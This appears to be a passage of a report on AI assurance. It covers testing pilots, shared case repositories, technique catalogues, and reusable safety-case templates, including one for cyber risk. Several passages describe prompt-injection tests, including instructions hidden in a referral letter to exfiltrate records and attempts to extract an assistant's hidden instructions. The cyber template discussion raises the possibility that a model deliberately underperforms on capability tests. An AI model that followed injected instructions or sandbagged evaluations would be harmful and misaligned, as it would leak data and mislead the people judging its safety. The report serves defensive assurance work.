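Fifteen interviews are enough to identify these problems but not to estimate how common they are. For many of the 14 challenges, the footnotes cite a single interview or focus group. Karner and colleagues describe their work as a snapshot that should lead to a larger study.

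### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's government took a more practical approach and had companies test real products. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) describes how the foundation, a government-owned non-profit, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Every application had to contain a language model or similar system and be in use or intended for use. The tester had to be a separate organisation and examine the whole application, not only the model. The organisers did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier for companies to take part, but it means outsiders cannot compare the faults the testers found.

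Each deployer first named the risks that mattered most to it, and the pair chose some of them to test in the time available. Inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent output was a priority for at least 15 of the 17 deployers. Unsafe content and breaches of industry-specific rules were the next most common priorities.

The pairs narrowed down the risks in two ways. Some started with a long published list and rated each risk for the application, which is easier to defend to a regulator. Others started with what the deployer and the people affected cared about, which was often quicker but could mean having to justify their choices later. The foundation reports that both approaches worked and that some pairs could combine them.

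After choosing a risk, testers still had to decide how to measure it. A test of whether a summary is "faithful" might check that the source supports every statement, or only that the source contradicts none of them. An invented detail could pass the second test but not the first. A general completeness score might also weight every fact in a medical report equally, even though a colonoscopy summary that leaves out the number of polyps could be useless. The foundation therefore advised testers to have a specialist in the field approve each measure.

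The most common difficulty was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 reported. Five had trouble with confidentiality, privacy or security, and four with getting enough of the specialists' time. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds. Most used only a few hundred test cases because they spent so much of that time deciding what to test and how.

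### How HTX and Knovel chose three risks

The AI Verify Foundation's *Productivity Co-pilot* describes how HTX, a Singaporean government agency that develops technology for public safety, worked with the testing company Knovel Engineering. HTX entered an assistant that let its staff upload documents, have them classified and summarised, and ask questions about them.

HTX considered what could go wrong in homeland security work and gave priority to three risks:

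| Risk | HTX's concern |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or incomplete information | A summary of a tip-off omits crucial context, and staff misread the facts |
| Inappropriate or unsafe content | Offensive or biased language damages the agency's reputation |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | The assistant reveals its hidden instructions, or shows classified material to someone without clearance |

Knovel reported that some risks became clear only after further discussion with HTX. This is some evidence for having the tester and the deployer choose which risks to test together, since the deployer knows the work and the tester knows how such systems fail.

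Knovel used 150 documents to test accuracy and completeness. It marked a summary correct only if it contained every relevant fact, so one missing date meant failure. It then used 100 documents for simulated attacks, measuring how many malicious documents got past the assistant's defences. It also measured how many legitimate documents the defences blocked, because an assistant could stop every attack by rejecting every document, which would make it useless.

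The tests did not cover all of HTX's concerns equally. The only disclosure measure the case study lists is whether the assistant revealed its hidden instructions. The case study lists no measure for showing classified material to the wrong member of staff, which could do more damage.

During testing, the two organisations also found that "accuracy" was a less clear requirement than they had thought. Answers were hard to mark because the assistant often drew conclusions that were not in the source. Suppose a tip-off mentions that a man visited a warehouse on three nights and hired a van on the fourth. If the summary says he was moving goods, that could be exactly the inference an analyst wants, or it could be an invention.

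### The limits of small tests

A test of 150 documents can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of missing it in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The discharge-letter assistant makes a harmful medication error in one letter in 250, so a test of 150 letters would miss that error 55% of the time, and a test of 300 letters 30% of the time.

Even specialists can get this calculation wrong. In a guest article in the pilot report, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI wrote that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The formula gives about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of catching it.

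*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional tests measure a system's immediate output and miss the "second-order effects" that follow once people use it. Doctors using the discharge-letter assistant, for example, might check drafts carefully in the first week and barely read them by the tenth. No set of test letters, however large, would reveal this, because the change is in how doctors use the drafts.

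They propose that evaluators first work out with stakeholders what matters in a particular setting. Testers would then try to make the system fail. Field tests would show how often those failures occur in ordinary use, with hundreds or thousands of people using the system over days or weeks while researchers recorded what they did with its answers.

*Reality Check* is a position paper, so it contains no experiment showing that field tests would find more. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of research is slow and expensive, needs protections for participants, and has no infrastructure yet. Their field tests would also be partly controlled, and doctors who know that researchers are watching may read more carefully than usual.

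Evidence from the other studies still supports their main point. The housing worker who could not find out how the model affected people's lives was asking about a second-order effect. In Singapore, testers could not use live data even though 16 of the 17 applications were already live (seven of them in beta or open only to selected users). In 12 cases a person was supposed to check the output, but deployers did not name excessive trust in the system as a risk.

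### Interviews, roundtables and pilots compared

| Method | Who took part | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about one system (Kim and colleagues) | Leaders, builders and, in one case, end users | Faults that nobody noticed, and decisions that nobody remembers |
| Interviews across a sector (Karner and colleagues) | Officials and suppliers, with a few other experts | How common each problem is |
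| Roundtables (UK government) | Assurance firms, other industry, regulators and quality bodies | Problems that people won't mention in front of rivals or regulators |
| Pilot (AI Verify Foundation) | Deployers and testing firms | Rare faults, long-term effects, and companies that refuse to take part |

A private interview is probably the best way to learn that a project began because the boss wanted to use AI, since few employees would say so at a roundtable. But interviewees can report only what they know. HTX and Knovel discovered the problem of unwanted inference by trying to score summaries, and might not have thought of it in six hours of questions. Pilots, however, start with a product that someone has already decided to build, so a pilot of the tagging tool might have shown that it tagged documents accurately without revealing that nobody wanted it.

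For a lab, this suggests interviewing people in several roles, then running a small test before settling the priorities. Even a few dozen scored examples can show that a client's stated need is ambiguous.

None of the four studies reports hearing from the people AI is used on, such as tenants, patients or people whose faces the police scan. The range of voices is also narrow geographically. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) points out that organisations in rich countries have developed assurance mainly for themselves, and that its methods reflect their values and ideas of risk. All 33 organisations in the Singapore pilot came from advanced economies. One of them, Fourtitude, was building a chatbot for clients in Malaysia and prioritised the risk of offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities there. Its tester had to write attacks specifically for that setting.

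### Shared needs and isolated ones

All four studies found a need for common standards. Kim and colleagues' interviewees described rules that were internal, improvised or different for every project. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants in the Singapore pilot asked for tests that would give the same result whichever firm ran them, and for a scheme to accredit testers. These requests are close to the British complaint that buyers cannot judge an assurance firm's quality.

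Almost as many of the studies report poor access to information. The two British studies treat it as a barrier across the market. In the Singapore pilot, some testers could not see the instructions given to the model, or follow what happened between a question and its answer. The British studies also report a shortage of people who combine technical and legal skills with knowledge of the client's field, whereas the Singapore pilot reported only some trouble getting enough of the specialists' time. All four studies mention cost, although the Singapore organisers did not consider computing costs significant in such a short exercise.

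The agreement is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the studies are not independent. Karner and colleagues cite the government's roadmap as evidence for the quality problem, so the two should not count as separate findings. PwC, which sells assurance services, tested two banks' applications in Singapore and sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that helped to fund the framework. Most of the people consulted also work in assurance or buy it, so they would probably want more of it. Still, the need for access seems well established, because testers in Singapore ran into the problem while testing.

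Some needs are prominent in only one study. The shortage of test data was the main difficulty in Singapore, but the British roadmap does not list it as a barrier. This is probably because the Singapore participants had to run tests, whereas participants in the other studies mostly discussed assurance in general. A lab planning its own facilities should therefore still take the shortage seriously.

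The demand for security clearance and government control comes from the defence study and probably does not apply to most hospitals or shops. Only Kim and colleagues emphasise an outside assessment before anyone builds the system. Their evidence for this is one failed tool and some lost memories, but the idea is easy to try, since an assessor could spend an afternoon asking the intended users whether they want the product.

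Singapore has since turned its pilot into a continuing programme, which began in July 2025 according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has also published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which recommends test methods for five risks. A new deployer can start from these methods but will still have to find test data that resembles its own work.

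## What do shared records of assurance practice contain, and are they used?

A hospital testing its first AI assistant will repeat a lot of other people's work unless it can look up what they found. Organisations have tried to build three kinds of record to help with this: case studies of systems that someone has already assessed, catalogues of techniques for testing or managing a system, and databases of attacks that people have used to make AI systems fail.

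### What a past case contains

MITRE planned a Use Case Repository with one entry for each client that completed its interview. In their protocol, Ward and colleagues divide each entry into a description of the system and a report on its risks. The description for the discharge-letter assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mission problem | Doctors spend too long on letters, and some patients go home without one |
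| Sector (16 options) | Health and wellness |
| Application area (6 options) | Natural language processing: drafting documents |
| Maturity | Late development |
| Workflow | Search the record, draft the letter, show it to a doctor |
| Algorithm type (6 options) | Machine learning: unsupervised, supervised and reinforcement learning |
| Human interaction | A doctor corrects and approves each draft |
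| Expected effects | Every patient leaves with an accurate letter |

The entry also has creation and last-update dates and a source, which can be a named person. The attached report contains the results of the interview, the lab's recommendations and the client's advice to anyone building something similar.

### How the lab finds similar cases

Before the client sees MITRE's map of needs, the lab looks for past cases that resemble the new one. Ward and colleagues propose four methods:

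1. **Manual:** staff skim the stored cases and pick the relevant ones.
2. **By category:** staff look for cases with the same sector, application area or algorithm type.
3. **By statistical text analysis:** software compares the wording of the descriptions, for example by finding topics from words that tend to occur together.
4. **By language model:** a model turns each whole case into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software returns the nearest ones. Staff might also be able to question the collection in conversation.

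The current protocol uses only the first two. Ward and colleagues treat the others as experiments for when the repository has more than 25 cases and the lab enters them in a more standard way. They don't explain the number, but a likely reason is that one person can skim 25 short descriptions in an afternoon, so software would save little time. A topic model also has to learn its topics from the collection, and 25 texts give it few patterns to learn from.

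That second reason doesn't apply to the language model, which has already learned from other text and could compare five cases. But its choices are hard to check with so few cases. If only one or two of them are useful to a new client, the lab can't tell whether the model picks better than a person does.

Category matching is unlikely to find an exact match in a small collection. Even if every client chose only one option from each list, there would be 16 × 6 × 6 = 576 combinations. If 25 cases were spread evenly across these combinations, a new case would have about a 4% chance of an exact match. The lab therefore has to rely mainly on partial matches.

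### Matching the discharge-letter assistant

Suppose the repository holds the three completed cases in the August 2024 overview by MITRE (2024): the cancer microscope, the hospital robot and the identity-checking systems. The overview doesn't assign them to the protocol's categories, so the labels below are guesses based on its descriptions. Bold type marks a match with the discharge-letter assistant.

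| Stored case | Sector | Application area | Algorithm type | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer microscope | **Health and wellness** | Computer vision | **Supervised learning** | 2 |
| Hospital robot | **Health and wellness** | Robotics | Knowledge representation and reasoning | 1 |
| Identity checks | Transportation | Computer vision | **Supervised learning** | 1 |

The microscope case comes first, and its main lesson is to test a system on poor inputs, which for the assistant might mean badly scanned notes. This is useful, but the robot case is probably more valuable, because the assistant could mix up patients too and the company has never tested for it. The identity checks are also relevant, because staff might trust them blindly, just as a tired doctor might approve letters without reading them.

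The interviewer can present at most three cases, so their order hardly matters when only three are stored. With 25 stored, 22 are left out, and a few health products that use supervised learning could easily take the robot's place.

The order also depends on who fills in the form. Ward and colleagues count software that plans a route to a goal as knowledge representation, so the robot has that label here. But its camera software may well have learned from examples, and an interviewer who also ticked supervised learning would give the robot two matches, the same number as the microscope.

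Supervised learning is so common that sharing it means little. Search engines often give rarer matches more weight, typically log₂(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of stored cases and *n* is the number with that label. If 20 of 25 cases used supervised learning, that match would score 0.3, while a sector shared by only two of the 25 would score 3.6. This weighting would rank the robot well above the identity checks, but it still wouldn't show that the robot and the assistant can go wrong in the same way.

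MITRE also intended to index cases by their assurance needs. This would help a client that already worries about mixing up patients, but the main reason to look at past cases is to find needs the client hasn't thought of and so can't search for. Comparing the full text of case descriptions might work better, since those for the robot and the assistant would both mention finding the right patient's record.

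Ward and colleagues point out that differences between two cases can be as useful as similarities. For example, the robot can read a patient's wristband, but the assistant never meets the patient, so the company would have to confirm identity some other way, perhaps by requiring a hospital number as well as a name.

### Whether MITRE's repository exists

The repository was still a "future effort" in October 2024, and there is no public sign that it has opened since. MITRE doesn't list it online among the lab's tools, though an internal version could exist.

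It would probably have started small. The five systems in MITRE's early trials were the microscope, the robot, a biometric system, a tool for searching policies and a tool that recommended courses of action. Together they would supply five cases toward the 25. The policy search tool may be technically closest to the discharge-letter assistant, since both have to find the right document, but MITRE's paper on the trials describes only the robot in detail.

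The paper also describes the AI Assurance Knowledge Base, the broader collection, which is missing from the online list of tools too. Its material came from scientific papers, government tools and commercial products. An investigator could search it by meaning instead of exact words and have a language model summarise the results. MITRE said it would keep adding to it, with outside contributions.

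### Catalogues of techniques

The UK's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques is public and has more entries. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) launched it in June 2023, initially with techUK, a trade association. In *From principles to practice* (2023), CDEI explained that companies wanting to assure their systems often didn't know which techniques existed or how to apply them.

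Visitors can filter the entries by sector, type of technique and other features. DSIT, the science and technology department that runs the portfolio, lists eight types of technique on its guidance page, *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. They range from bias audits to mathematical proofs that a system meets a requirement.

A typical entry comes from Advai, a company that sells AI testing. It describes Advai Insight, a dashboard that summarises the risks of a company's AI models for managers without technical training. Under standard headings, Advai explains how the product relates to the government's principles for AI regulation, why it took this approach, and what the benefits and limitations are. The entry names no customer and gives no measurements, so readers can't tell whether the dashboard has ever caught a fault.

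*Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a method instead of a product. Suppliers and government customers fill in a shared template with evidence about an AI system's performance, security, supply chain, legal position and ethics. This is more useful to a hospital than a product description, because the hospital could copy the headings into its own purchasing process. But the paper doesn't report any results from using the template, so this case study is also closer to a proposal.

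The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is international and includes a much wider range of material, such as software, guidelines, training courses and formulas for measuring a system. Anyone can submit a tool, even one they didn't make. The OECD also automatically collects popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It measures popularity by how many people have bookmarked or copied a project, which indicates interest but not whether the tool works. ChatGPT assigns some of the labels, such as the project stage at which a tool is useful, and the OECD says a person then reviews them.

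The quality and purpose of the entries vary a lot. One recent addition to the OECD catalogue is an open-source test of whether hidden instructions in documents can hijack an AI assistant. It runs five attacks on three models, with no defence and with each of four defences, and separates attempts from attacks that did harm. A tester could adapt it for an assistant that reads patient records. Another recent addition is a beginner's tool that reads a spreadsheet and charts how often each group of people gets approved. It would be little help in testing an assistant that writes discharge letters.

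### Attacks in ATLAS

MITRE's public database ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) draws on real-world attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It separates attackers' aims (tactics) from the ways of achieving them (techniques), and lists mitigations that can stop particular techniques.

For the discharge-letter assistant, the tactic might be to steal medical records. A technique would be to hide instructions in a referral letter that the assistant later reads, and a mitigation would be to stop the assistant from sending anything outside the hospital. A security team can use entries like these to check whether each attack would succeed against its own system.

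The team can also automate some of this work with Arsenal, a tool MITRE and Microsoft developed to turn knowledge in ATLAS into simulated attacks. Readers of an entry in the UK Portfolio, by contrast, usually have to contact a supplier or work out how to apply the method themselves. But ATLAS is about attackers, so it won't help the company find medication errors that don't involve an attacker.

### Evidence of use

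The Portfolio had 14 case studies at its launch, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *AI assurance techniques*, Whittaker's undated article about a later update, put the total at 72. The total had reached 75 by June 2026. GOV.UK's automatically generated *Document type* page still showed 75 in November, so growth appears to have nearly stopped.

The OECD's catalogue is much more active. The 20 newest entries in a November 2026 listing were all added within about a month, 14 of them between 4 and 12 November. The listing does not show the total number of entries.

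These figures measure supply, and a catalogue with many entries may still have few readers. On their main pages, neither DSIT nor the OECD gives visitor numbers or an example of a decision that an entry changed. There is better evidence of demand than of use, since DSIT says that CDEI's research found an appetite in industry for more repositories of assurance techniques. But people who ask for a catalogue in an interview may not use it when they have a product to test.

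Vendors value being listed. In *PySyft featured in UK DSIT Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*, OpenMined called its software's entry "recognition" of its work. This suggests that companies use the catalogues for marketing, whether or not buyers consult them. In 2025 the UK government still reported that buyers struggled to tell good assurance firms from bad ones. This doesn't show that the Portfolio goes unread, because it doesn't rank or endorse its entries, and buyers who read it could still have this problem.

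The evidence that ATLAS is used is somewhat stronger. More than 100 government and industry organisations have helped shape its mitigations, and MITRE's lab uses the database for red teaming and to look for risks. Both points come from MITRE, though, and the organisations that contributed to the database may not rely on it.

MITRE's protocol would make it easy to measure whether past cases are used, because the interviewer records a case's number beside any need it prompts the client to add. A lab that showed three cases in each of 20 interviews could count how many of the 60 showings produced a new need, and how many of the new needs made the client's final list of about six. If almost none did, the lab could improve its search method or stop maintaining the repository. DSIT and the OECD would find use harder to measure because they rarely see what a visitor does next, but they could ask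 people who download something or contact a supplier through an entry.

### Confidential cases

Companies have little reason to publish their own faults, and the organisers of Singapore's pilot didn't even ask to see the test results.

MITRE's remedy was to ask permission. After the interview, the lab emails the client its draft report and explains that the report will go into a repository, that staff could cite it in discussions with other customers, and that the client can name anything it would prefer not to share. The protocol's two sample emails from before the interview don't mention any of this, so a client might learn about the repository only after spending six hours describing its product's weaknesses.

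Asking at the end probably makes the interview franker and still lets the client withhold things. But the client is likely to withhold the most embarrassing faults, which are often the ones other clients most need to hear about. The stored cases would then make AI systems look safer than they are.

Another remedy is to remove names. MITRE planned to add anonymised incidents from ATLAS contributors to its knowledge base. Anonymising works for attacks because a technique usually makes sense without the victim's name. It works less well for whole cases, because the sector, application area and workflow that make a case easy to find can also identify the client. For example, few hospitals have a robot that measures vital signs with a camera, so mentioning one could reveal which hospital it was. A lab could keep the full case private and let its staff share only the fault and the fix, but outsiders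 would then be unable to check the details.

The Alan Turing Institute suggests writing disclosure into contracts, because suppliers may be reluctant to tell a government customer everything about a system. This would help the customer, but it wouldn't put the information in a public record.

### Entries written by vendors

Companies tend to present their own products favourably in a public catalogue. The Portfolio's main remedy is a section on limitations, which appears to be compulsory, but its effect depends on the writer. The Alan Turing Institute acknowledges that its method needs experts from several fields and considerable staff time. Advai warns that technical experts may still have to interpret the results. The other main limitation it lists is really an instruction to customers to keep the dashboard connected to all their models. Neither entry reports how often the approach misses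 a problem.

Government staff also screen submissions. According to techUK's *AI Assurance case studies*, an early submission form, CDEI would "sift and quality assure" the answers based on their relevance to assurance, trustworthiness and the government's principles. Screening for relevance may not catch exaggerated claims.

DSIT says that including a case study doesn't mean the government endorses it. The OECD is less consistent. It says its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a disclaimer on the same page says it has not vetted or endorsed the tools. It also called the British case studies "vetted" when it agreed to republish them. Holistic AI, a company with several tools in the catalogue, understandably described them as "approved".

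A better remedy is to publish accounts from people who have used a tool. The OECD invites these and links each one to the tool it describes. However, their independence depends on who wrote them, and some come from the Portfolio, where the tool's maker often wrote the original. A case study that a buyer finds in both places is therefore a single source.

### Different words for the same need

If one team records a fault as "patient misidentification" and another as "wrong chart retrieved", a search for either phrase will miss the other entry. Sector categories also differ. MITRE adapted its sectors from a United Nations list of government functions, while the Portfolio uses Britain's classification of industries. MITRE's scheme puts police and military systems in separate sectors, but both could come under "Public Administration & Defence" in the Portfolio.

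MITRE tried two remedies. The first was the map of needs, which Ward and colleagues matched to the terms in existing frameworks. The map works only if everyone who enters a case uses it, and other organisations have their own schemes. The second was search by meaning, which works without agreed terms and could connect the two descriptions of the patient mix-up. It helps less when one word has several meanings. A search for "transparent" systems could return one that explains its answers and another whose owner merely publishes its policies, so the searcher still has to read the entries.

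### Entries that go stale

Advai's entry dates from December 2023 and shows no later update, so a reader would have to ask the company whether the description of the dashboard is still accurate.

The OECD has the clearest remedy for outdated entries. It invites organisations to update their entries in regular reviews and removes any that have not been updated for two years. A developer could replace a model several times in that period, so an entry could meet this rule while containing test results for a model that is no longer used.

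The date on an entry can also make a tool look newer than it is. The OECD added TrustLLM, a set of tests for language models, to its catalogue in October 2026, although the researchers had presented it in 2024. Sorting the catalogue by date would place it among the newest tools.

MITRE's form records when someone last updated a case, but the protocol has no rule for when to review or remove one. A single expiry date for each case would probably be too crude, because an error rate may be out of date after the next software update, while the hospital robot's lesson about confusing patients will still apply wherever patients have similar names. A lab could keep the description of the fault indefinitely and attach a model version and an expiry date to each measurement.

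## Can a safety argument be reused?

A hospital can learn from a past case what went wrong with someone else's system, but it still has to explain why its own system is safe. Much of that explanation would be the same for any assistant that drafts medical letters. Several groups have therefore published the reasoning with the details left blank for others to fill in.

### The parts of an assurance case

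At the top of an assurance case is a claim, such as "the discharge-letter assistant does not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of medication errors". The claim needs a context, which includes the version of the model, the hospital, the number of letters and the person who approves them. The writer then splits the claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly:

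| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Drafts almost always give the dose in the record that the assistant retrieved | A test on realistic patient records |
| Doctors correct most of the wrong doses | A trial in which researchers plant errors in drafts |
| The hospital will notice if errors become more common | A monthly check of sample letters, with a named person responsible |

Engineers usually draw this structure as a diagram. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes two common notations. Claims Arguments Evidence has the three components in its name. Goal Structuring Notation has six: goals (claims), strategies, solutions (pieces of evidence), context, assumptions and justifications.

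The argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next, and Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and works only if the parts cover the whole. The table above doesn't meet this condition, because the assistant could copy a dose correctly from the wrong patient's record. Substitution replaces a claim about the real world with a claim about something similar, such as a test, and works only if the two are similar enough. The writer states each of these conditions as a "side-claim", and should also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, the errors that researchers plant may be easier to spot than real ones.

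An argument pattern keeps this structure but leaves blanks for the details, as in "[system] does not expose [people] to an unacceptable risk of [harm] in [setting]". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building whole cases from reusable modules, in which users replace only the specific claim and the evidence. It offers four patterns, including one for systems that keep changing and one for decisions that depend on a threshold.

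Replacing only the claim and the evidence is risky, because side-claims can also stop being true in a new setting. Suppose 400 of the hospital's 10,000 drafts a year contain a dangerous dose and its doctors catch nine in ten of them, leaving 40 harmful letters. A second hospital copies the argument, using the same test results for the model and its own log showing that a doctor approved every letter. If its busier doctors catch only half of 400 such errors, 200 harmful letters get through. The second hospital has completed every part of the argument, but its log records only that doctors clicked "approve", not how many errors they caught.

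### The Turing and York platform

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York built the free, open-source Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform for writing and sharing assurance cases. They wanted to extend these cases beyond physical safety to goals such as fairness and explainability.

According to the TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a team uses a graphical editor called the Case Builder to write a goal claim, add "property claims" about the project or system, and link these to evidence. Colleagues can comment on any element, for example to question whether a test supports a claim. The team controls who can view or edit the case, and can then publish it. Other users can browse public cases and patterns in the Discover section and adapt them for their own projects.

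The platform has an entry in the UK Portfolio, the government's catalogue of assurance techniques. That entry, *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, advises teams to start early in a system's design, when they can still change the design if the argument is weak. It warns that a good case may take a lot of time and involve many people. Patterns should help most with this work, since a small company could start from an experienced team's reasoning.

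There is little public evidence of uptake. The Portfolio entry links to a report on validating the tool and its patterns in digital mental healthcare, but neither the entry nor the platform's own description gives the number of users, published cases or adapted patterns. Grants since 2021 show that funders are interested, but not that teams reuse one another's arguments. Public figures could understate use, because an organisation can run a private copy. The platform's managers could learn more by counting the published cases that began as someone else's pattern and asking those teams what they had to change.

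### A template for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI published a much more detailed template in November 2024. It sets out an "inability argument", which is that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) had earlier sketched such an argument but did not claim it would be enough for a real system.

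The template connects a broad claim about cyber risk to test results in four steps:

1. **Risk scenarios.** The developer describes who might attack, how, and what the target would be. In the main example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, looks for and exploits weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
2. **Proxy tasks.** Testers cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.
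3. **Thresholds.** The developer estimates how well people with different skills would do on the same tasks. The model passes as safe if it cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
4. **Test results.** Testers measure the model working alone, with some human guidance, or as an assistant to human participants. They also have to show that they got the best performance they could from the model.

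Each step depends on assumptions, and the template has no evidence for some of them.

| Part of the argument | What has to be true | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Separating cyber risk from other risks | The list of risks is complete, and several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one | Outside assessments, in a future full safety case |
| Dividing attacks into conventional and novel | Every attack is one or the other | None: Goemans and colleagues call this logically true |
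| Choosing scenarios | The list includes the easiest attacks, and a model that cannot help with those cannot help with harder ones | Expert input and outside review |
| Choosing tasks and thresholds | The tasks predict real attacks, and the scores match people's real abilities | Experiments and expert estimates |
| Checking the tasks | Nothing matters except the choice of tasks and thresholds | None |
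| Choosing how to test | The tests cover the ways an attacker might use the model | Expert input |
| Interpreting a low score | The testers tried hard enough, and the model did not deliberately do badly | Independent review, extra training on the tasks, and monitoring of new techniques |
| Checking for other causes | There is no other important reason for the model to underperform | None |

The supposedly logical assumption depends on how the template defines conventional and novel attacks. Conventional attacks use well-understood techniques that are "currently observed", while novel attacks use methods that are "currently unknown". A technique that researchers have described but nobody has yet used fits neither definition.

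The claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks is weaker still. Its evidence is that the developer will monitor for such attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim. The missing argument matters because monitoring may limit the damage from a new kind of attack, but it does not show that the model cannot carry one out. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could happen faster than a developer can respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

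The thresholds could also mislead. A model that solves a task in one run out of 20 gets a low average score, but if the runs are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Under the template, a model helps attackers only if it raises them to a higher skill level, so a model that let the same criminals attack 100 times as many targets would not count. Goemans and colleagues list this as a problem for further research.

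They also treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions could use probabilities. Using probabilities could change the conclusion considerably. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the claims are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If even one claim were false, the case would no longer show that the model was safe, though the model might still be safe.

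### Models that outgrew the template

The inability argument was reasonable for most models in 2024. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. The institute also found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

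A simulation does not directly test the template's main scenario, in which a person with little security training gets help from a model. But a model that can carry out the whole attack alone may need little from that person. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, provides more direct evidence, reporting that the company's model Astra has reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it step by step. No developer could truthfully make the template's central claim about such a model.

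The template also gives little help once a model fails. The developer tests the easiest attacks first and, if the model cannot help with those, infers that it cannot help with harder ones. If the model can help with the easy ones, the developer has to examine the harder scenarios separately. Raising the threshold from "apprentice" to "expert" might let the model pass, but it would not make the apprentice-level attacks acceptable.

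Inability arguments may also soon fail for models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer cannot recall a downloaded model, so its safety case has to remain true as attackers find better ways to use the model.

Several parts of the template are still useful. It can still support a case for a weak model, although the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warns that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold. For stronger models, developers have to argue that safeguards will prevent misuse, and the institute published an example of such a case in May 2025. The inability template's scenarios and tasks can help testers identify which attacks the safeguards should stop.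 The institute also expects these cases to include some inability claims, for instance that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

The requirement to get a model's best performance has become more important because the AI Security Institute has found that an agent's measured ability changes with its computing limit. A developer who copied the template along with a computing limit from 2024 would no longer meet this requirement, and could get a low score from a dangerous model.

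### What a shared template saves

A developer with a template does not have to work out from scratch which questions a cyber safety case should answer. The template includes questions that are easy to forget in an ordinary test report, such as who would take the model offline in an emergency and whether the testers had an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

Shared templates also make cases easier to compare. If one company measures how well apprentices do on the tasks and another asks two experts to guess, a reader can find both answers under the same claim and see which is stronger. The AI Security Institute reports that writing out the inability argument revealed many specific disagreements among people who gave feedback. This evidence is modest, but it comes from using the template. Templates plausibly save time, but none of these papers measures whether they do.

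Older industries have looked to standardisation for similar reasons. NEI Magazine's *A catalyst for change* describes a British review of nuclear regulation that criticised safety cases as disproportionately large and complex. The article suggests that companies could explore simpler, more standardised processes.

### The Nimrod warning

The best-known objection to safety cases is based on the loss of a British military aircraft that had been declared safe in its safety case, drawn up in 2004–05. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in an area with no automatic fire suppression.

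Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him calling the actual case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

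Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, gave more detail in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The original manufacturers wrote the case without help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base. They handed it over as complete during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly controlled. He found that military safety cases in general tended to follow a "repetitive, mechanical format" and to give the answer the customer wanted. He also warned that the complexity of GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, gave false comfort.

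Haddon-Cave blames the Nimrod crash on people who had already decided that the aircraft was safe and did not look hard for reasons why it might not be. He does not blame a copied argument, so the case is weaker evidence against templates than it may seem. A template could still make this mistake easier, because the conclusion is already written at the top and writers fill in the blanks to support it. Goemans and colleagues' remark that earlier language models had not led to novel attacks could encourage the same complacency, although they add that future models might.

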